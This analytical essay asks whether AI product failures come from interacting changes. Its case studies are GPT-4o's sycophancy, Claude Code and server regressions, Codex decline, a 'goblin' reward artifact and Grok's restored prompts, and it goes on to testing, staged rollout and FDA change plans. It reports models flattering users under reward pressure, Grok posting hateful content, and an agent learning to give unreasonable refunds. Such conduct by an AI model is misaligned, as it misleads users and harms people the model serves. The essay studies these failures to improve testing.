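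OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine them in one model and evaluate it before launch. The April adjustments included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

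Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal makes a flattering answer worth 1 point less than a candid one, and each of three changes makes it worth 0.4 points more. Let d be the flattering answer's total advantage in reward. If the original model flatters half the time and training penalizes moving away from it, the odds of a flattering answer settle at e^(d/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.2, the results are:

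| Changes in force | Advantage of flattery | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.7% |
| One | −0.6 | 4.7% |
| Two | −0.2 | 26.9% |
| Three | +0.2 | 73.1% |

Each change alone raises flattery by about four percentage points, so adding up the separate effects predicts 13% for all three, but the actual figure is 73%. The changes interact strongly even though the rewards simply add up. Introducing the changes one at a time would also end at 73%, but a team that measured flattery after each change would see it rising and could stop.

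A single change worth 1.2 points would also produce 73%, so the mechanism does not require a combination of changes. The published accounts disagree about whether one change or a combination caused the failure. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days before the longer report, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The later *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that teams examined the parts of the update and found a single cause: training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. If so, the failure does not meet even the first criterion for a new kind of failure, that no single change produces it.

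Some of the sycophancy also predated the April changes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too.

OpenAI could settle the question by training the model once without the thumbs-up signal and once with that signal as the only change, then comparing both with the full update. Its reports include no results from such an ablation, and it does not appear to have published any since.

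The best outside evidence comes from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separately measured several possible sources of sycophancy. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the model should have corrected or challenged the user.

User ratings can reward flattery, but the effect was weak and depended on who gave the ratings and what they were judging. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, users preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. This 8.6-point gap widened to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In a dataset with annotators from five countries, the less agreeable answer to such claims was preferred slightly more often.

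Memory had a clearer effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Memory may therefore have contributed to the April failure, although OpenAI found only that it made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with an automated judge, using 20 values, such as supportiveness, chosen because they were likely to reward agreement. Emphasizing a value instead of suppressing it raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 0.34 points after ten training steps and 2.95 points after 1,000. A short test of a new reward signal could easily miss an effect that grows this slowly. The researchers never combined ratings, judges and memory, so their results don't show whether the three worsen each other's effects.

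OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and it did well on the company's standard test sets. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users, people preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model felt off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the model anyway. Such a test might have caught the problem in the finished model, whether one change or several caused it.

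### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding assistant had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

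| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | 34 days |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | 15 days |
| Length limits added to the instructions | April 16 | April 20 | 4 days |

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and the third began six days after the second had ended, so the three could not all have interacted. Users nevertheless experienced them as one long decline. Each change affected a different share of traffic, which made users' reports inconsistent and hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints.

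Anthropic lowered the effort setting from high to medium because, at high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks with much less delay. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change.

#### The bug that erased reasoning

The second change was meant to save money. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning at every turn, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. A cache makes this cheaper, but the cached text expires when a session is idle. Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. A follow-up message in the middle of a task could remove even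 the current turn's reasoning. As the model lost more of this record, it became forgetful and repetitive. The missing text also prevented the cache from working, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, concerned how messages queue on the server. The other changed how the program displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed the bug even when they tested the version that customers had. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

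The display change and the bug clearly interacted, but the combination was better than the bug alone. Suppose a session scores 70 normally, 60 with the bug, 70 with the display change and 70 with both. Using the formula in the first section, the interaction is 70 − 60 − 70 + 70 = +10. Positive interactions can be dangerous too, because they hide a fault from the people testing the system while it continues to affect other users.

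#### The length limit

The third change was an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in the final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing, so it released the change with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the word limits.

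The drop was the same for both models, so there is no sign that the limit interacted with the simultaneous change of model. Anthropic says that the limit did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", but the ablation it describes cannot confirm this, because removing a line measures its effect when all the other lines are present. Anthropic does not give the line's effect without the other changes. It also does not say how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores vary by chance. If it ran dozens, one might show a 3% drop by chance.

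### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic had faced a similar problem in August and September 2025, when three faults in the systems that run its models lowered the quality of responses. The models' weights had not changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* describes the faults, and Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives some of the dates.

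| Fault | Models and dates |
|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for a different context length | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4 |
| A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests, August 26 to September 5; Opus 3 also affected |

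According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a digest of Anthropic's technical report, the routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a change to how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. If misrouted requests succeeded half as often as usual, say 35% of the time instead of 70%, the average success rate would have fallen by only 0.3 percentage points at first and by 5.6 points at the peak.

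The routing fault and the change in load balancing are the clearest example of a harmful interaction in these incidents. The fault alone affected few requests, and balancing traffic differently should do no harm when every server suits the requests it receives. Making the two changes 24 days apart did not help, because nobody had detected the fault when the second change arrived. The interaction was not a new kind of failure, since making the changes in the opposite order would have misrouted the same requests.

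The overlap between the three faults also slowed diagnosis. Each produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* dates the fix for the faulty server setting to September 2, when the other two faults were still active. Anyone watching the overall volume of complaints could have thought that a correct fix had failed. On September 9, Anthropic announced that it had resolved two separate issues but was still looking into reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later, it found that the second issue had also affected Opus 3.

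The evaluations failed to detect the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, the company explains in passages reproduced in *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong, unless users had submitted them as feedback.

### Looking for a combination one cause at a time

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding assistant, Codex, after launching a new model for it in September 2025. Its own usage and main product statistics showed no obvious problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a dedicated team spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

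The team found several minor faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. A bug in how the system restricted the model's choice of tokens made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and recreated it, which caused problems if something interrupted it after the deletion but before the file was recreated.

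Another cause came partly from a change in how people used Codex. When a long session fills the context window, Codex summarizes the conversation and starts again from the summary. The team's tests confirmed that performance falls with each summary, and a growing share of sessions needed summarizing. Users were also connecting more external tools.

The team also ruled out two months of prompt changes, web search, and two stray newline characters in the model's input as causes of the decline. It concluded that no single large fault explained the decline, which probably came from a combination of shifts in behaviour and smaller problems.

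That conclusion is reasonable, but testing one suspected cause at a time cannot show whether the causes interact. Testing every combination would have been impractical. The team began by removing more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. Sixty flags have 1,770 possible pairs, before counting larger groups. Removing them reduced the number of combinations that could cause trouble, but did not show whether any combination had caused it.

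The team also missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the outside developer johnzfitch, traces a problem to a security measure that runs before the program's main code. The measure first shipped in version 0.43, on October 1, 2025. OpenAI had tested every version from 0.40 onwards and found no regression. The developer reported the cause in January 2026, with a way to reproduce the problem, and a fix followed the next day. An inquiry that finds only small faults may therefore have missed another ordinary bug, so a combination of those faults is not the only remaining explanation.

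### A reward that outlived its purpose

Some changes keep having effects after their developers have withdrawn them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 came out, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. Its use grew further in later models, and OpenAI eventually noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

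For the same training problems, engineers compared answers that contained the word "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. A reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Engineers applied this signal only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but its use of the words grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. Some of the model's answers also became training data for later models, which could strengthen the habit.

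OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause of the goblin mentions, and it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor, although it never offered that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

This resembles the loop that Lin, Deng and colleagues warned about, in which one component's fault enters the training data and returns in the next model. One reward signal was enough to start it, so the failure did not initially come from a combination of changes. It is unclear whether reusing the answers multiplied the effect, because OpenAI does not compare training with and without them.

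Old instructions can also return by accident. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted hateful content on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that a code update had brought back instructions xAI had already abandoned, and that they were live for 16 hours. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said it had used "multiple ablations" to identify three lines as the main causes. These lines told Grok to be blunt without fear of causing offence, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging, human way.

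xAI published no scores for these lines, separately or in combination, so one line alone might have been enough to cause the failure. The lines could plausibly be worse together, since a chatbot that matches the tone of a hateful post is less likely to moderate its reply if it is also allowed to give offence.

### Which failures were interactions?

The table sorts the faults according to the published evidence. An overlap means that a fault caused harm on its own, even if the timing of the other faults made it harder to find. Durations run from the start of the release to the fix or reversal.

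| Fault | Duration | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 5 days | Undetermined | Accounts disagree, and there is no published ablation |
| Claude Code: lower effort | 34 days | Overlap | Less reasoning lowers quality by itself |
| Claude Code: erased reasoning | 15 days | Overlap | The bug did harm by itself |
| Claude Code: display change hiding that bug | Not given | True interaction | One change suppressed the other's symptoms |
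| Claude Code: length limit | 4 days | Undetermined | Its effect without the other prompt changes is unknown |
| Claude servers: routing and traffic balancing | 30 days | True interaction | The second change greatly enlarged the first fault |
| Claude servers: corrupted output | 8 days | Overlap | One wrong setting was enough |
| Claude servers: compiler bug | 10 days for Haiku 3.5 | Undetermined | The bug was latent, so another change may have triggered it |
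| Codex: hardware and language switching | Not given | Overlap | Each had its own identified cause |
| Codex: overall decline | Not given | Undetermined | The team tested causes singly |
| Codex: security measure | About 100 days | Overlap | One change was enough |
| Goblins | About 4 months | Undetermined | The separate effect of reused data is unknown |
| Grok's old instructions | 16 hours | Undetermined | There are no separate results for the three lines |

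Only two of the cases clearly involve interactions between changes, and in one of them the interaction hid harm instead of causing it. Both involved finished changes to ordinary software, so neither is a new kind of failure. The GPT-4o update is the best remaining candidate for a harmful interaction between learned changes, but the evidence for a single cause is at least as good.

Company accounts are unlikely to settle the undetermined cases. Only the companies can rerun the old versions, and they tend to summarize the results in a sentence, without margins of error. They also have reputations to protect, and it is less embarrassing to blame a combination of individually sensible changes than a bad decision. In both incidents, Anthropic stressed that it never degrades its models on purpose. The companies' explanations may still be true, but their interest in protecting their reputations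 is a reason to want the underlying scores.

The incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Companies publish long accounts when many users have complained and the cause was hard to find, so confusing overlaps are overrepresented compared with simple faults that engineers fixed quickly. Nobody investigates combinations that worked well. But engineers who look for one cause at a time may stop once they find a plausible one, so some interactions will go unrecognized. Finding two interactions among thirteen entries is therefore almost no help in estimating how often simultaneous changes go wrong. For that, a company would have to publish results for all its updates, including the successful ones.

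## Can testing and staged release find harmful combinations?

A company can look for clashes between changes before its users find them, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. Ten optional changes allow 1,024 versions of the system. Even checking only for clashes between pairs would mean testing 56 versions: the old system, ten with one change and 45 with two.

A less demanding routine is to test each change separately, combine the ones that help and release the result to a small share of users first. Both steps can miss a harmful pair of changes. Better-designed tests can catch it with far fewer than 1,024 versions, but they still take a lot of compute when each version needs its own training run.

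### Testing changes in combination

A factorial experiment tests changes in combination as well as separately. With two changes, it includes the four versions needed to calculate an interaction. A team that tests one change at a time never runs the version with both changes, in which the assistant in the first section dropped to 60.

Factorial experiments also get more information from each run. Suppose a team has three changes, A, B and C, and every measurement has the same random error, with variance σ². A full factorial experiment has eight versions. If the team runs each once, four runs include A and four do not, and B and C appear equally often in both groups. The effect of A is the difference between the two averages, which has a variance of

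σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2.

The same eight runs measure B and C just as precisely. With one-at-a-time testing, the team compares each changed version with the old system. To match that precision, the team needs four runs of the old system and four of each of the three changed versions, or 16 in total.

The factorial estimate of a change's effect is an average over versions with and without the other changes. That average can be misleading when changes interact strongly. In the first section's example, the new instructions add 2 points without the new tool and subtract 13 with it. Their average effect is −5.5 points, which is not their effect in any version the team could release. The team therefore has to look at the interactions as well as the averages.

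A team can skip some versions, but it may then attribute a drop in score to the wrong change. With three changes, it could test only A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. Suppose the original system scores 70, A has no effect, and B and C each add two points alone but lower the score to 66 when combined. The four versions then score 70, 72, 72 and 66. The two with A average 68 and the two without it average 72, so A appears to lower the score by four points, even though the drop comes from combining B and C.

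Larger designs avoid this confusion. Standard designs for ten changes can estimate all 45 pair interactions from 128 versions, if groups of three or more changes do not interact. Building that many versions is practical when the changes are switches in a harness, because a program can do it automatically.

### Adding a change and removing it

A team can measure the effect of one change in a group by adding it to the old system or by removing it from the new system (an ablation). The two results differ whenever the change interacts with the others, as in these invented scores.

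| Pair of changes | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | First change's value when added | First change's value when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks for the same error | 70 | 78 | 78 | 79 | +8 | +1 |
| A tool and the instructions for it | 70 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 0 | +10 |
| New instructions and a search tool that clash | 70 | 72 | 73 | 60 | +2 | −13 |

The gap between the last two columns is the interaction. Adding a change to the old system shows whether it helps there, and removing it from the new system shows whether it still helps. A team that wants to simplify a harness should therefore remove changes one at a time and measure again after each removal. In the first row, removing either check alone lowers the score by only one point, but removing both lowers it by nine.

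A team can also find a clash with few tests by starting from the full combination and removing each change in turn while keeping the rest. If exactly one pair among ten changes is harmful, the score recovers only when the team removes a member of that pair, so ten tests identify both members. The method fails if two changes can each cause the same harm alone, because removing one leaves the other in place.

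To divide a gain or loss among changes, a team can average each change's effect over every order in which the changes could be added. This average is called the Shapley value, a term from game theory. For the clashing pair, it assigns −5.5 points to the instructions and −4.5 to the tool, which add up to the total loss of ten. But these figures don't show the most useful fact, which is that removing either change eliminates the loss. Ten changes have more than 3.6 million orders, so in practice the team would have to average over a sample of them.

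Ablation is harder for learned changes. Switching off a reward signal after training doesn't change the model, because the weights already reflect the signal, so the team has to retrain the model without it.

### How many trials a test needs

An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so small differences in success require many trials. Suppose a team wants to detect a fall from 70% to 67%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. The number of trials for each version is then about

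(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,800.

Comparing two versions therefore takes about 7,500 trials. Detecting a three-point interaction takes about 30,000, four times as many. With the same total number of trials, each of the four versions gets half as many, which doubles the variance of its average. The interaction estimate also combines four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance again.

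A large harmful interaction takes far fewer trials to detect. The −15-point interaction in the first section's example would need only about 300 per version. A team can also detect harm without measuring the interaction, by comparing the full combination with the old system. This is an ordinary two-version test, so detecting a three-point fall takes 7,500 trials. The other 22,500 trials in the interaction test help explain the fall.

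The team can reduce these numbers by running both versions on the same tasks, which cancels out differences in difficulty. If the two versions get different results on 10% of tasks, about 860 tasks are enough to detect a three-point fall.

Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. With 45 independent comparisons and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 90%. A threshold 45 times stricter lowers that chance to about 5% but roughly doubles the number of trials needed, to more than 60,000 for three-point interactions. But a factorial experiment can use the same trials for every pair, because each trial provides information about all ten changes.

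When a change affects training, repeating or adding test tasks is not enough, because two training runs of the same recipe can produce models of different quality. More test tasks give a more precise measure of those particular models, but not of how much quality varies between runs. Suppose success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of two points. Even with unlimited test tasks, detecting a three-point difference between two recipes would take 14 training runs, and detecting a three-point interaction between two changes would take 56.

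A gate such as VACE's is attractive because it requires no extra training. But it can only test whether the model and harness work well together now, so it might reject a harness that would have been better after more training.

### How often ordinary product changes clash

Companies with millions of users run something close to a factorial experiment every day. If a program makes a separate random choice for each user in every A/B test, each user gets a random combination of old and new features. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (O'Brien and Tang, 2011) reports that Google tests almost every change that might affect users' experience, including new machine learning algorithms for ranking and selecting content.

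Overlapping tests can interfere with each other. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* gives the example of one test that turns an advertisement's text red and another that turns its background red. Either change might be an improvement alone, but users who get both cannot read the text. When Microsoft expects such a clash, it avoids running both tests on the same users at once.

Analysts at Microsoft measured how often tests unexpectedly clashed in four major products that each ran hundreds of tests a day. For one day per product, they checked every pair of tests on every measure to see whether the effect of one change depended on the other. If no changes interacted, 5% of these comparisons would still pass a 5% significance threshold by chance, 0.1% would pass a 0.1% threshold, and so on. The results were very close to that pattern. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the analysts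 found no interactions in three products, and in the fourth they found them in one comparison in 50,000. No change brought a significant benefit alongside one version of the other feature and significant harm alongside the other version.

The correction makes smaller interactions hard to find. With 300,000 comparisons, for instance, an interaction would have to be more than twice as large as the smallest effect an ordinary test could detect with the same users. Microsoft accepts that it may have missed differences such as a gain of 10% for some users and 11% for others, but points out that these would rarely change a decision to release a feature.

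A second study found many more interactions. Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley (2024), in *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery*, analysed 27 experiments at a large online retailer, covering nearly 1.8 billion user sessions. They checked each experiment for interactions with the 50 others that overlapped with it most often. On average, 21.4% of these interacted significantly with it, compared with the 5% or so that chance alone would produce.

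The interactions also seemed to distort the results. In 68% of the experiments, the standard analysis showed a positive effect on purchases, while a statistical model that accounted for the overlapping changes showed either significant harm or no significant effect. The opposite error occurred in 14%.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to from these figures. Abbasi and colleagues used a looser threshold and a very large amount of data, so they could detect very small interactions. They also defined the true effect of a change as its effect when users get none of the other experimental changes. That definition suits a scientist studying one change in isolation, but a company that plans to keep the other changes needs to know the effect with them in place. The estimate of the isolated effect also depends heavily on the model, because 58% of sessions included at least four other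 changes.

Their simulations suggest another explanation for some of the distortion. The standard analysis went wrong when users who got one change were more or less likely to get another. When changes reached users independently, it was accurate even if the interactions were strong. However, the simulated interactions were equally likely to help or harm, so they could cancel out, and real ones may not.

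#### Does this apply to learned components?

The Microsoft results are good evidence that finished changes to separate features rarely ruin one another. They are much weaker evidence about agents, because an agent's instructions, memories and tool results all enter the same model, whereas a page's layout and its ranking of search results affect users in fairly separate ways. An agent's parts can depend heavily on one another, as they did when researchers moved the trained weights in CoEvoBench to another harness.

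An A/B test also compares finished versions. It can show that a new model works badly with a new harness, but not how they would have performed if they had been trained together. To find that out, the company would have to train a separate model for each combination before the test.

Staged release can also miss harm in products that learn from their users. Suppose a company tries a new harness on 10% of users and trains its next model on everyone's sessions. If the harness produces bad training data, the next model may get worse for all users. A comparison between the two groups would miss that part of the harm because both would decline together. To measure it, the company would have to train a different model on each group's data and keep the groups separate.

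### Releasing to a few users first

No test before release covers everything that users do, so companies often expose a small group first. A typical staged rollout works as follows:

1. The team chooses what to measure and how large a decline will stop the release.
2. It gives the new version to about 1% of users and picks a control group of the same size that keeps the old version.
3. It compares the two groups over the same period, so that a busy day or a news event affects both equally.
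4. If the results are acceptable, it expands the release in stages, perhaps to 10%, 50% and then everyone, with a comparison at each stage.
5. If a measure falls too far, it restores the old version.

The same method works for machines. Google Cloud describes testing infrastructure changes on 1% of Google's machines, with another 1% as a control group, before releasing them in waves. Every program on a chosen machine runs with the change, so the test can detect effects on neighbouring programs that a test of one application would miss. Microsoft also uses A/B tests when releasing infrastructure changes and reports that they uncover problems other tests may miss.

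A staged rollout is good at catching large faults that appear quickly and affect the chosen measures. If a system handles a million sessions a day, a 1% test group gets 10,000 of them, which is enough to detect a fall in success from 70% to 67% within a day. Rare faults are harder to detect this way. One that ruins 0.25% of sessions lowers average success by at most 0.25 percentage points, and detecting that drop would take about 530,000 sessions per group, or 53 days. A program that checked for the fault's specific symptom, such as a sudden change of language, would find about 25 cases on the first day.

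Behaviour that nobody measures can pass every stage, as GPT-4o's flattery did when the A/B test counted users' approval. Harms that develop slowly can also pass if each stage is short. The customer-service agent that learned to give unreasonable refunds became unsafe only after dozens of conversations, and a two-day stage would end long before most users had that many. Keeping a small group on the old version for several months would help, although the company would have to maintain that version and those users would miss any improvements.

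#### When two rollouts overlap

Staged rollouts can hide a harmful pair when two of them happen at once. Suppose the clashing instructions and search tool reach users independently and on the same schedule. The average score then follows the earlier formula for partly installed changes, 70 + 2u + 3v − 15uv, with u and v now standing for the shares of users who have the instructions and the tool. Each team compares users who have its own change with users who do not:

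| Share with each change | Share with both | Measured effect of instructions | Measured effect of tool | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | +1.85 | +2.85 | 70.05 |
| 10% | 1% | +0.50 | +1.50 | 70.35 |
| 25% | 6.25% | −1.75 | −0.75 | 70.31 |
| 50% | 25% | −5.50 | −4.50 | 68.75 |
| 100% | 100% | no control group | no control group | 60.00 |

At 10%, both changes still look beneficial and the average score has risen. If both teams then go straight to full release, the score drops by more than ten points. Keeping the two groups of users entirely separate would make the problem even harder to detect, because nobody would have both changes until the final release and each change would look good at every earlier stage.

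Releasing the changes one at a time exposes the clash much sooner. Once everyone has the new instructions, the average score is 72. When the tool then reaches 1% of users, their average is 60, and about 240 sessions in each group are enough to detect the difference. At 10,000 sessions a day, that takes less than an hour. This is a strong argument for releasing changes one at a time, even if the team developed them together.

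The team could get the same warning by deliberately giving both changes to 1% of users at the start, each change alone to two other groups, and neither change to a fourth. This is a small factorial experiment on real users. It is the better choice for parts that depend on each other, such as a model and its tool format, because releasing one to everyone first would break the product.

#### An outage that a staged rollout missed

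Google's cloud services failed around the world on June 12, 2025, after two changes made two weeks apart. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added code for checking quota policies, which limit how much of a service customers can use. They released it region by region without trouble, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. On June 12, such a policy arrived with some fields blank. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and the program that checks requests crashed everywhere.

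The new code failed only in combination with the policy, which would presumably have been harmless with the old code. The staged rollout could not expose the fault because it tested the code without the data that triggered it, and the policy was not rolled out in stages. Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes, but one large region took nearly three hours to recover. The same could happen to an agent if its developers release code in stages but update its prompts, skills or shared memory everywhere at once.

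### More code and larger releases

AI tools are increasing the number of changes that need testing. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded by revising how it tests, monitors and reverses changes. If a company puts 20 changes into each release instead of 10, the number of pairs of changes rises from 45 to 190. Releasing the 20 one at a time would still create all those pairs, but the team could test each new change against the current system, using 20 comparisons in total.

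Google's DORA research programme runs the best-known survey of software delivery. Its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* found that people who used AI more reported faster delivery but also more instability, meaning a less reliable delivery process. The 2024 survey had linked AI to slower delivery and more instability, with instability rising an estimated 7.2% for every 25% increase in AI adoption. Teams therefore seem to have become faster without solving the instability.

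The researchers suspect that large batches are part of the reason, because they are harder to review. They measured batch size by the number of lines in a change, the number of changes in a release and the time needed for a task. In teams that worked in small batches, AI adoption had a more positive link with product performance and was also associated with less friction at work, but the gain in individual effectiveness was slightly smaller.

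These results support small batches, but Google does not report that small batches make AI-assisted delivery more stable. The survey compares people at one point in time, so better-run teams may simply be more likely to work in small batches. The researchers also considered 15 practices and ten outcomes, so some of the links they highlight, out of 150 possible, could be due to chance.

The researchers looked for evidence that fast repairs make instability harmless and found none. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout, even among heavy users of AI. Teams that often used their tools for reversing changes did report better team performance with AI, so reversal is useful even if it does not cancel out the harm.

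Newer data suggest that some of the problems have eased. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter from the testing company CircleCI, describes 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. The success rate for shared code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures faster. But on a typical day, activity on the separate copies of the code where developers prepare changes was 40% higher than in the first quarter. More unfinished changes at the same time mean more combinations that nobody has tested yet. CircleCI sells the kind of testing it recommends.

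### Change plans for medical devices

Medical device regulators have had to decide in advance which changes to a learning system are acceptable. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement poorly suits software that improves as it learns from new data. A 2022 law lets the manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

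The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether software or people will make them.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
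- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The FDA replaced this guidance in August 2025 but still recommends the same three parts. Neither version is binding, so manufacturers can propose other ways of meeting the law.

In its 2024 guidance, the FDA says a manufacturer should test the entire device after each modification and also test the planned modifications together. The impact assessment should discuss how one modification affects another and describe their combined effect. A plan should also include only a limited number of specific modifications. With three optional changes, a manufacturer could test all eight possible versions of the device.

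Each new version has to be compared with both the original device and the previous version. As with an agent's revisions, the comparison with the original can catch small losses that add up over many updates.

If a modification fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the modification out. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This rule prevents it from repeating a noisy test until a bad update passes.

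The FDA does not ask for a full factorial experiment, which would test every combination of changes. A manufacturer that makes two changes in sequence would never test the second change alone, so it could not calculate the interaction between them. Testing in sequence is usually enough for safety, because no patient would use a device with only the second change. It is less adequate when devices adapt to local conditions, which the guidance also allows. Two hospitals could then have different combinations of changes, and a test of one would not cover the other.

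This approach would be hard to apply to a self-revising agent, because its developers cannot list in advance the edits it will come up with. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests setting limits on the possible changes. Developers could similarly let an agent revise its memory and skills, for example, while keeping its permissions and safety tests fixed. They would still have to test the whole agent after each revision, because a revision within the limits can conflict with an earlier one.

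## How fast should automated AI research change its own systems?

A medical device manufacturer can list its changes in advance because people plan them. At the leading AI companies, models now write most of the code and lead part of the research, so the companies can change a model, its harness and its training much faster than before. How fast they can safely do this depends on how quickly developers can find and reverse a harmful change, which the best-known measures of research pace don't include.

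### How fast AI research is going

The amount of code written is the simplest measure of how fast a system is changing, but it is a poor one, because a short edit can alter a model's behaviour more than a long one. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

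Another measure is the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share along with the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

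The 26% figure is Claude's rating of its own contribution, and it measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI.

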